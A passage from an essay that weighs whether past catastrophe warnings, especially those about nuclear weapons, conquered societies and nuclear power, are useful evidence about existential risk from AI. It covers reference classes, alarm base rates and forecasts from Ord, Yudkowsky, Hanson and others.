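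Ord's estimates also show that the history of nuclear weapons can support little of the argument about AI. Nuclear war accounts for less than 1 percent of his total risk, and AI for more than half. He based his 10 percent figure for AI on reasoning about AI itself, and a reader who rejects that reasoning can't recover the figure from that history. It does support the more general point that people can now build things capable of destroying whole societies.

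The time-of-perils view also implies urgency on a much longer timescale than most AI warnings do. At Ord's estimated risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving four centuries. At 1 percent per century, it would have the same chance of surviving about seventy. Ord therefore thinks the dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries before people either reduce the risk or fail. He wants action now, but this argument gives no reason to single out the next ten years.

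It also matters whether the danger will ever pass. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If every later century is as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, surviving this century gains humanity only about five more on average. The claim that this time is uniquely decisive holds only if a safer period follows, and no society has yet reached one that could serve as evidence.

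### Conquered societies

Another reply to the sceptics is that unprecedented things have happened to some people. Suppose that in 1519 an adviser to the Aztec emperor heard that strangers had landed on the coast in enormous boats. Priests had long warned that the sun might stop rising, and had always been wrong. The adviser might sensibly have ignored the news as another story about the end of the world, but two years later the Spanish and their allies had taken the capital.

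Many other peoples in the Americas, Australia and the Pacific had a similar experience, and disease often caused most of the deaths. Wiblin and colleagues note that diseases from Europe may have killed as much as 90 percent of the population of the Americas. People who worry about AI find these cases a closer match than religious prophecy. The invaders were few but had weapons and knowledge that the other side lacked, and AI systems might likewise begin with a small foothold and a large advantage. If the reference class is societies that met a technologically stronger power, the base rate of disaster is high.

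However, this class has its own problems. People tend to remember the societies that fell and forget those that met a stronger power and adapted, as Japan did after American warships arrived in 1853. Technology also only partly explains the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where smallpox and thousands of local allies helped the Spanish enormously. And most of these disasters came without a warning. Nobody in the Americas could have predicted the epidemics, so the conquests are not evidence that people who predict catastrophe tend to be right.

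The conquests are better evidence against treating a clean record as a guarantee. By Laplace's rule, a people who had gone three hundred years without an invasion would put the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 302. That estimate is reasonable until the invaders' ships appear, but it would be a fatal mistake to keep using it afterwards, when there was direct evidence to examine. The conquests therefore support the peril claim only in its most general form, that a civilization can be destroyed by something outside its experience. Judging whether AI is such a threat requires evidence about AI.

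A correct warning might not have saved these societies either. After Māori tribes in New Zealand obtained European muskets, they fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids between 1807 and 1837. Each tribe was right that it needed to arm quickly, and those that armed first could take land from their neighbours. But the arms race killed a great many Māori and was a disaster for them as a whole.

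## The view that the record says little about AI

Estimates of the chance of disaster from AI can differ only because people using the same method chose different past cases. Comparing AI with religious prophecies gives a chance near zero, while comparing it with the arrival of Spanish ships gives a high one. Some people conclude that no set of past cases resembles AI closely enough to settle much, and that finding out how dangerous AI is requires studying AI itself. People who fear AI hold this view, as do some who think the fear is overblown.

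### Reference class tennis

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) makes the best-known case for this view, in reply to taw's claim that beliefs in a new world never come true. It begins with the experiments behind the outside view's good reputation. In one, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had usually finished such work, the students said one day before the deadline.

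Yudkowsky compares predicting from past cases to drawing balls from a barrel. After enough draws, a person can predict the next ball fairly well without knowing who filled the barrel or how. The method works when the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other, and when much the same forces produced them all. These conditions hold for a student's next essay, but Yudkowsky thinks they don't hold for self-improving AI.

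When cases fail the test, people can choose whichever class gives the answer they already favour, which Yudkowsky calls reference class tennis. For AI, taw chose prophecies, while the economist Robin Hanson chose four past jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Hanson worked out that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, it would be the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, two changes that made everything before them a poor guide to what followed. Whatever happens with AI, one of the three will be able to claim in hindsight that his class was obviously the right one.

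Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes, and accepts that the resulting predictions will be weak and vague. But vague predictions are hard to refute, as the sceptics complain, and reasoning about a kind of machine nobody has built has no record of success either.

Hanson made a similar point in the comments. He denied trying to end the argument, and said that inside and outside views differ only in degree. An outside view sorts cases by surface features that many people have found useful, while an inside view relies on longer chains of reasoning about hidden features. He asked how well other people had done when they based forecasts on ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". The question is fair, since we also need some reason to trust a theory about AI.

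### A count of unprecedented events

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already had this argument in 2005, on a mailing list for futurists. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took. He quoted the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who thought the second method, the "outside view", was much more likely to be realistic if people used both with equal skill. Yudkowsky answered that no past situation was similar enough to AI.

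Hanson turned this objection into a reference class. He proposed collecting cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened, then measuring how many of those events occurred and how long they took. The proposal is clever because forecasters can no longer avoid the outside view by saying that AI is unique, since other people have said the same about other things and been right some fraction of the time.

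Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what his class of cases would show when he chose it. He asked why Hanson had not picked all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. He added that no ready-made list of cases existed, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the successes or the failures, depending on their thesis. Hanson answered that people can do statistics on any set of data, and that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He pointed out that simple formulas that add up a few weighted factors often beat experts' intuition.

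Researchers could partly address Yudkowsky's complaint about memory by choosing their sources and rules before looking up any outcomes. But Hanson's class would include predictions of moon landings as well as of Last Judgments, so its success rate would be better evidence about the transformation claim than about the peril claim. In the exchange, Hanson described the count but did not carry it out.

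*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) suggests a compromise in which a forecaster uses several reference classes, gives more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusts the result for what is known about the case. Muehlhauser gives the example of processor speed, which had risen for decades and could have been expected to keep rising based on the trend alone. But there were physical reasons to expect that heat and power consumption would stop the rise, and in 2004 they did.

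A researcher checked the industry's technical roadmaps to see whether anyone had predicted this. Engineers had described the obstacles well in advance and accurately predicted when they would take effect. But they did not fully believe that the trend was in danger, and the roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still gave target speeds that proved far too high.

Using several reference classes is probably better than using one, but forecasters still have to choose how to weight them. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that the estimated chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined.

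The phrase "outside view" has also become a problem, because people now use it for much more than reference classes. They apply it to extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. People have even described Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive as both an inside view and an outside view. The experiments with shoppers and students support only the use of close past cases, but the other methods gain credibility from them by sharing the name. Defenders of the phrase reply that speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that most people still pay too little attention to base rates. Both sides could agree to name the method. Without the label, it is easier to see that "I distrust this because it sounds like science fiction" is a weaker argument than "nineteen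 of the last twenty such projects failed".

### What one false alarm proves

Even if the old fears about coffeehouses were groundless, that would be almost no evidence about AI. Everyone already knew that people sometimes fear harmless things, and an opponent could just as easily name a fear that came true.

A longer list helps only if its compiler did not select cases by their outcome. Suppose one person thinks 90 percent of alarms are false and another thinks 50 percent are. If they pick an alarm at random and it proves false, that favours the first estimate by 1.8 to 1. Ten random picks that all prove false would favour it by more than 350 to 1. But someone who searches several centuries of newspapers for ten false alarms will find them whichever estimate is right, so that list favours neither.

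People have also failed to worry about real dangers. Tobacco killed many smokers, and leaded petrol poisoned children, before most people took either seriously. Anyone who discounts alarms because people tend to panic would therefore need to show that panic is more common than neglect. Both were ordinary hazards, but so were most of the things on the lists of silly alarms.

People who worry about AI also argue from single hand-picked cases. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has used the story to warn against assuming that superintelligent machines are impossible. Some people who found the story persuasive now admit that it resembles the coffee argument. A sceptic could answer with perpetual motion machines, which experts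 correctly called impossible. The Rutherford and coffee cases refute only the views that superintelligence is certainly impossible and that every alarm is true, respectively.

### How false alarms change the odds

A fair sample of alarms would be much better evidence, but alarms can be useful even when nearly all of them are false. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that prominent people raise the alarm about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones. They would give 90 true alarms and 2,970 false ones. Only 2.9 percent of the alarms would be right, but anyone who heard one should still nearly triple their estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, which was 1 percent before the alarm.

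If people also raise the alarm about 90 percent of the harmless technologies, there are 8,910 false alarms for the same 90 true ones. An alarm is then right 1 percent of the time, which was the chance of danger before anyone raised it, so it is useless as a warning but is not evidence of safety.

A warning would be evidence that a technology is safe only if people warned less often about dangerous technologies than about harmless ones. Some sceptics come close to saying this when they argue that most of the great disasters came without warning. The last row of the table shows what would follow if they were right.

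| Alarms about dangerous technologies | Alarms about harmless technologies | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Stories of false alarms can't show that the last row describes the real world, because they leave out the dangerous technologies.

A run of false alarms also reveals little about whether an alarm is useful. About 97 percent of alarms are false in the first row, where the alarm is useful, and 99 percent are false in the second, where it is useless. Thirty random alarms would all be false about 41 percent of the time with the useful alarm and 74 percent of the time with the useless one, so such a run favours the useless alarm by less than 2 to 1. The record of turning-point claims contains perhaps a few dozen cases, many of them related, which is too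 few to show whether such claims are useful alarms.

### People who keep warning

The same people often warn about a technology repeatedly, and each failed warning seems to make the next less believable. Alexander (2024), in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, works out how much trust such people should lose. He imagines a voter who thinks there is a 1 in 10 million chance that a certain party would end democracy during a term in office. A friend says 90 percent. If the voter trusts both judgements equally, the combined estimate is 45 percent. After the party has served three terms and democracy has survived, the estimate should fall to 0.09 percent.

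The friend has lost nearly all credibility, and the voter has moved most of the way back to the original estimate. But the friend's errors are no reason to go below the original estimate. A friend who had said 2 percent would have lost very little trust, because three safe terms are likely under that forecast.

Alexander also gives an example in which the danger grows. A doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine, then ignores similar warnings about 250 and 500 milligrams and is fine again. The doctor now looks like a fraud, so the patient takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor never made a false prediction, because the doctor said only that each new dose might be dangerous. Alexander thinks that people who call for safety tests on each larger generation of AI models are in the doctor's position.

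The comparison depends on the drug having a lethal dose, and sceptics doubt that AI has an equivalent. Alexander answers that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That is a good reason to expect serious harm at some level of ability, but expecting AI to destroy a civilization requires a further argument. His defence also covers only cautious warnings, since a doctor who had said that 100 milligrams would certainly kill the patient would deserve to lose the patient's trust.

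### The low starting rate

A sceptic who accepts this arithmetic still has a strong reply. A useless alarm gives people no reason to change their estimate of the danger, which for new technologies starts low. Even a good alarm can't raise a very low estimate by much. If 1 in 10,000 technologies threatens civilization, an alarm that triples the odds raises the chance to only 3 in 10,000. On this argument, people who fear AI must supply better evidence of their own, not just complain that the record is poor evidence.

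The reply is right about who has to produce the evidence. But the low starting rate also comes from a reference class, all new technologies, and nearly all of those are things like zips and dishwashers. Someone who thinks that machines more capable than people don't belong in that class will reject the rate for the same reason that Yudkowsky rejected taw's. The starting rate also leaves out whatever researchers learn from testing AI systems, which they can do even if past claims about technology are a poor guide.

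Some sceptics don't rely on the low rate either. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, though they call this a matter of degree. Past drivers are a good guide to car accidents, and an insurer's estimate might change by 20 percent with a different set of records. Political crises are harder to predict from past cases. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these cases shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Asteroids are a rare exception among threats to humanity, because astronomers can work out the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones.

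Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's track record can justify trusting their estimate of a very unlikely event. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good except that they never give a figure below 1 percent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answered separate sets of questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that Brier scores would rank them correctly. If they answered the same questions, it would still take about 80,000.

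They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of such numbers, since a state owes its citizens reasons they can examine. That standard is hard to meet for anyone who cites a 10 percent chance of extinction as grounds for limiting AI. The argument doesn't support an estimate of one in a million either, because that figure would also need a reference class or a theory.

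## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Supporters of all three views of the record cite the history of nuclear weapons. They can even quote the same physicists, because those physicists' warnings combined many claims that had different outcomes.

### Szilard's warnings

The historian Bernstein writes in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission, and tried to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and that the United States should start its own programme. He was right that a bomb was possible but wrong about Germany, whose wartime project never produced even a working reactor. By 1945 he was warning about the consequences of the American bomb he had asked for.

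In the spring of 1945, Leo Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died before he could read it. Szilard expected the bomb's role after the war to be "far more important" than its role in the war, as quoted in CERN Courier, and he predicted that using it would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. In July, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. He and his 69 co-signers said that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, the cities of every nation would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

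Szilard's warning has held up well. The arms race began, and missiles that could reach their targets in under 40 minutes followed. He was describing a standing danger, so his warning could come true without a war.

### World government or ruin

In November 1945, scientists at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee said that atomic power "can make life immensely better, but it can also destroy it entirely". Some of them then wrote to 154 prominent people to ask for advice on setting up a world government, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*.

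The American government tried something slightly more modest. In January 1946 it set up a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, and the committee's technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal, produced a plan in March. They reasoned that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on bombs, because reactors and bombs need the same uranium and many of the same plants, so a government could hide military work inside a civilian programme. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous plant. A government that wanted bombs would then have to seize a plant openly, giving other countries perhaps a year's warning.

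Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead". He added penalties that no country could veto, and proposed that the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. Neither Lilienthal's group nor Baruch gave a probability or a date for the disaster they hoped to prevent.

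Einstein became chairman of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. In its first appeal for funds, he warned that the world was drifting "toward unparalleled catastrophe", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. In November 1946 the committee set out to raise a million dollars to teach the public six "statements of fact". Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed the statements in full, and they are unusually easy to assess individually.

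| Statement in 1946 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Countries can make atomic bombs cheaply and in large numbers, and the bombs will become more destructive | Borne out, except perhaps for "cheaply" |
| There is no military defence against them, and none is likely | Borne out so far against a large attack |
| Other nations can rediscover the secret by themselves | Borne out, though spies helped the Soviet Union |
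| Preparing for atomic war is futile and would ruin the social order | False about the social order |
| If war breaks out, atomic bombs will be used and will "surely destroy our civilization" | Undecided for a world war, false for smaller wars such as Korea |
| The only solution is international control and, ultimately, the end of war | False if a solution means avoiding nuclear war until now |

Miron counts this warning as a false alarm, but quotes only the end of the fifth statement and leaves out its condition, that war breaks out. The physicists were predicting what a war would do, and that prediction is still unresolved.

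In the summer of 1947 the chemist Harold Urey told a meeting of the committee that war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had the bomb, which he expected within eight years. Einstein said such a war might kill two thirds of the people on earth. TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947) noted that nobody could check this figure scientifically. The committee called for a supranational government and said that "nothing less is realistic".

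The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, sooner than Urey expected, and the war did not follow. Forecasts of the Soviet bomb had ranged from two years to never, and nearly all that reached Truman were wrong, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The chemist Irving Langmuir guessed three years, which was close. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, had told senators it would take 20 to 60 years. TIME's *Science* reported both guesses in an account of a book by the atomic scientists, who warned of the arms race that "there is not much time". In this case the alarmed scientists understood the technology better than the official trying to reassure people.

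They were less reliable about politics. Urey expected the American people to lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell. In a retrospective on the book, *One World or None*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2007) praised Urey for foreseeing the fear and secrecy the bomb would bring, and another contributor for foreseeing cruise missiles. But it thought Szilard's plan for international inspection by scientists looked naive.

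### Deadlines that passed

In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring "something quite unforeseeable", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilization would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would hold all the major weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018) includes this among many failed nuclear forecasts. It did fail, since the century ended with several nuclear powers and six billion people.

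Russell was more careful four years later, after tests of the hydrogen bomb. Russell and Einstein (1955), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, pointed out that a country could now build a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and that its fallout might spread very widely. They and nine other scientists wrote that a war with many such bombs might "quite possibly" end the human race. They knew of no expert who thought the worst was certain, though "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They proposed giving up war altogether. They thought a ban on nuclear weapons would be a useful first step, but that both sides would start building them again as soon as war broke out.

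*Scorpions in a Bottle* (Engineering and Science, 1961) said that the pessimists of 1945 had "turned out to be right", because the arms race they feared had arrived.

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was "not a risk but a certainty" that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. Mueller's *Quiet Cataclysm* (1995) reprints the full passage, which makes this prediction conditional on countries reaching no agreement on tests, the arms race accelerating and other countries joining in. Mueller's later article leaves out these conditions.

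In a 1960 speech, C. P. Snow predicted that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years unless countries agreed to restrict nuclear arms. That condition helps his forecast only a little. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached a limited agreement in 1963 to stop testing everywhere except underground, but the arms race continued, and France and China joined in. No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident in those ten years, though there were serious accidents. Within a month of Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion.

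The strategist Herman Kahn expected a cataclysm by 2000, and perhaps by 1965, unless people thought more seriously about nuclear strategy. In *Are We on the Road to War?*, Szilard (1962) wrote in January of that year that the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were "slim". If "slim" means one chance in ten, his estimate implies about a 20 percent chance of war starting each year. He wanted to found a political movement, and asked his audiences whether they would give two percent of their income to its campaigns. The Cuban missile crisis came nine months later, but the war he thought likely did not happen.

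Forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb were also too high. In 1960 John F. Kennedy thought there might be ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the next election, in 1964. There were five, and there are nine today. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) also cites a CIA director who thought a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable".

Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war is barely a turning-point claim, because it left people nothing to decide. Three years later, Jonathan Schell wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* that people would either "sink into the final coma" or rid the earth of nuclear weapons, and he found it hard to believe that they would not have to choose soon. He did not think a nuclear war was certain to cause extinction, but he argued that people had no right to take the chance, because nobody could rule extinction out and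 a mistake would be final. More than forty years later, humanity has survived and still has nuclear weapons.

### Arsenals and near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. The end of the Cold War contributed to the decline, as did treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, particularly those of 1987 and 1991. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

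Nearly every account of how close the world came to war includes the B-59 incident. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped calm the captain down.

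Historians disagree about much of this. Other veterans of the flotilla doubted that the captain meant to fire. It is unclear whether he needed Arkhipov's consent, as popular accounts claim. Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain took this for an attack.

The second incident took place on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket flames. Petrov had no power to launch anything, though he is often called the man who saved the world. Some experts on Soviet forces think his superiors would have waited for confirmation from ground radar, which could not have come. Others stress how tense that month was, since Soviet fighters had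 shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

Mueller writes that none of the predicted disasters has happened, so "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated". Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that the near misses show that the risk is real.

Mueller's alternatives leave out many possibilities between them. If there were ten serious incidents, each with a 1 in 10 chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 35 percent, which is lucky but hardly the best luck in history. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it would be about 90 percent. The number of close calls therefore matters less than how close each one was, and even the people in charge disagreed about that. Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, while McGeorge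 Bundy, his national security adviser, thought they were no worse than 1 in 100.

### The chance of nuclear war in a year

A probability of nuclear war means little without a time period. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, gives the example of a 0.1 percent annual risk, which comes to about 1 percent over ten years and 10 percent over a hundred.

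Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ widely. In 2008 Hellman put the annual chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to a world war at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. He multiplied the frequency of events that could start such a crisis by the chance of each step from there to war. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled a different route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Their central estimate was about 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.02 to 7 percent.

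In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these figures are roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year.

Mueller would put the figure even lower. He argues that Soviet leaders did not want a third world war after two ruinous ones, and cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the Warsaw Pact's plans and found that all of them assumed an attack by NATO. This is good evidence that a deliberate Soviet invasion was unlikely, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a false alarm or a frightened submarine captain starting a war that nobody wanted.

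All of these figures are far below the 20 percent a year that Szilard's remark implies. In the late 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a leading strategist, wrote that deterring general war over the next decade would be "hard at best", but at the end of the Cold War he said that the likelihood of such a war had never been very large.

### Nuclear winter

Whether a nuclear war could end civilization depends heavily on what it would do to the climate. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. There it would block sunlight for months, and the cold and dark would ruin harvests far from any target. Other researchers soon used better models and found a milder effect, which some of them called nuclear autumn.

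Studies using modern climate models have revived the severe version of the nuclear winter prediction. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, and that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion. These totals depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated fires from a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that very little soot would get that high. Robock and others objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

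Landau-Taylor, in his Palladium essay, thinks the theory of nuclear winter has failed its tests. He says activist scientists built the models to frighten world leaders, and that smoke from oil wells burning in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted. He adds that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but cleared faster than the models implied.

The Canadian case supports both sides. The sun heated the dark smoke and lifted it to about 23 kilometres, as the theory of nuclear winter requires, but chemical reactions removed it sooner than expected. That is a reason to expect a shorter nuclear winter, but it does not show how much soot a burning city would produce. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies found large uncertainties at each step from the explosions to the harvests. Landau-Taylor's conclusion that a nuclear war would be "just another devastating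 war" is therefore about as speculative as the forecasts of extinction.

### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known measure of nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, introduced in 1947 by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago had founded two years earlier. Midnight stands for global catastrophe, but the time shown is not a probability. Each year the magazine's Science and Security Board sets the hands in consultation with a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the hands move according to whether people have taken steps to deal with the threats.

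On 27 January 2026 the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) blamed aggressive great powers, three conflicts involving nuclear states, and the approaching end of New START. It also cited climate change, artificial pathogens and AI, so this setting is not comparable with one from the 1950s, when the clock was only about nuclear war.

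Nobody can score the Doomsday Clock as a forecast, because its settings do not correspond to probabilities of disaster within a given time. It also does not register sudden dangers. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, and the next change, in 1963, moved it back to 12 minutes. At the end of the Cold War it stood at 17 minutes, though the two sides still had tens of thousands of warheads.

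Mueller finds that public fear of nuclear weapons also followed political tension far more closely than the size of arsenals. American publishers brought out fewer than 16 books on nuclear issues in the four years to 1980, then 80 in 1983 alone. The arsenals had already been enormous for a decade, but now there was a plan to station a few hundred more missiles in Europe, and a new president, Ronald Reagan, talked about prevailing in a nuclear war. After 1990 the fear almost vanished, although most of the warheads remained.

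### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

Many people badly wanted nuclear physics to produce something good as well as weapons. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, felt that civilian nuclear power would atone for a nearly universal feeling of guilt, according to RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy*. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, famously told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted longer lives and an end to famine. Some historians think he meant fusion, but the public took him to mean the reactors that the government was about to support.

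This was a transformation claim that included no warning of danger. It was wrong about prices, since reactors proved expensive to build and nuclear electricity has never been close to free.

Official forecasts of nuclear capacity were at first somewhat low and later far too high. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission expected about 40 gigawatts of American capacity by 1980, and the country had slightly over 50. By the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000, but there were 104. The International Atomic Energy Agency forecast in 1974 that the world would have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts by the end of the century, but it had about 350. The forecasters had assumed that a short period of fast growth would continue. After 1973 demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then turned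 many people against the industry.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17 percent in the 1990s and is now about 9 percent. France gets roughly two thirds of its electricity from reactors, so the technology could do much of what its supporters hoped where a government was determined to build it. "Partly borne out" is a fair grade for the claim that nuclear power would become a major source of electricity. Experts mostly underestimated the computers and phones on Miron's list, but the experts in charge of nuclear power overestimated it by a factor of ten.

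### Grading the nuclear warnings

The claim that nuclear weapons would transform the world has mostly proved true, since a few countries can now destroy any city on earth within an hour and no defence can reliably stop them. Mueller objects that this power has changed history very little. The other two parts have to be graded separately for each warning.

| Warning | Likelihood stated | Remedy demanded | Peril | Urgency |
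|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Committee, 1946–47 | Certain if war came | World government | Undecided | False |
| Russell, 1951 | Near certain by 2000 without world government | World government | Undecided | False |
| Russell and Einstein, 1955 | "Possible" | End of war | Undecided | Undecided (no date) |
| Snow, 1960 | Certain within ten years without arms limits | Arms limits and a test agreement | None claimed | False |
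| Kahn, 1961 | Firmly expected by 2000 without better strategy | Serious strategic thought | Undecided | False or averted |
| Szilard, 1962 | Ten years of peace unlikely | A political movement | Undecided | False |
| Morgenthau, 1979 | Inevitable | None | Undecided | False |
| Schell, 1982 | None given | Abolition of nuclear weapons | Undecided | False |

The last column gives strong evidence to a sceptic who wants to grade the whole record "false". Nearly everyone who gave a deadline was wrong about it. Several also insisted that only one remedy could work, whether world government, the end of war or the abolition of nuclear weapons. As with Baldwin, governments refused the remedy, and the predicted ruin has so far not followed.

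The near misses support the grade "averted" by showing that the danger was real. Defenders of that grade can cite several preventive measures: the direct line between Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban crisis, locks that stop anyone from arming a warhead without a code, and treaties. Even Mueller grants that "a healthy appreciation of the dangers" led to better practices in strategy and safety. Kahn had asked for roughly those practices, so he has the best claim to this grade.

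Many people also credit a taboo against using nuclear weapons, which the warnings may have strengthened. Mueller thinks instead that generals found the weapons useless. During the Gulf War, Colin Powell found that seriously damaging one Iraqi armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and he had the analysis destroyed. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, a reader's commentary on Mueller's book, agrees that people exaggerated the danger but says it is hard to know how much the weapons mattered in preventing a major war. Since nobody can rerun the Cold War without the treaties or the taboo, it is plausible that some accidental explosions were averted but unproven that a world war was.

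The central claim about the danger of nuclear weapons is still "undecided", because research on nuclear winter can't yet establish what an all-out war would do, and such a war could still happen. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) pointed out that a new pair of superpowers might arise later this century and handle a crisis "less well or less luckily" than Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

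The warnings in these eight rows are closely related, so they should count as far fewer than eight independent cases in any larger tally. They concern one technology and mostly one conflict, the Cold War. Szilard, Urey, Einstein and Linus Pauling served on the same committee, and Einstein and Pauling also signed the 1955 manifesto.

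## Genetic engineering

The alarm over genetic engineering in the 1970s is easier to judge than warnings about all-out nuclear war, which has never happened. Scientists paused the experiments they feared, wrote safety rules, and then went ahead with nearly all of them. No epidemic followed, either because the rules prevented one or because the danger never existed.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA every time it divides.

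### The pause and the rules

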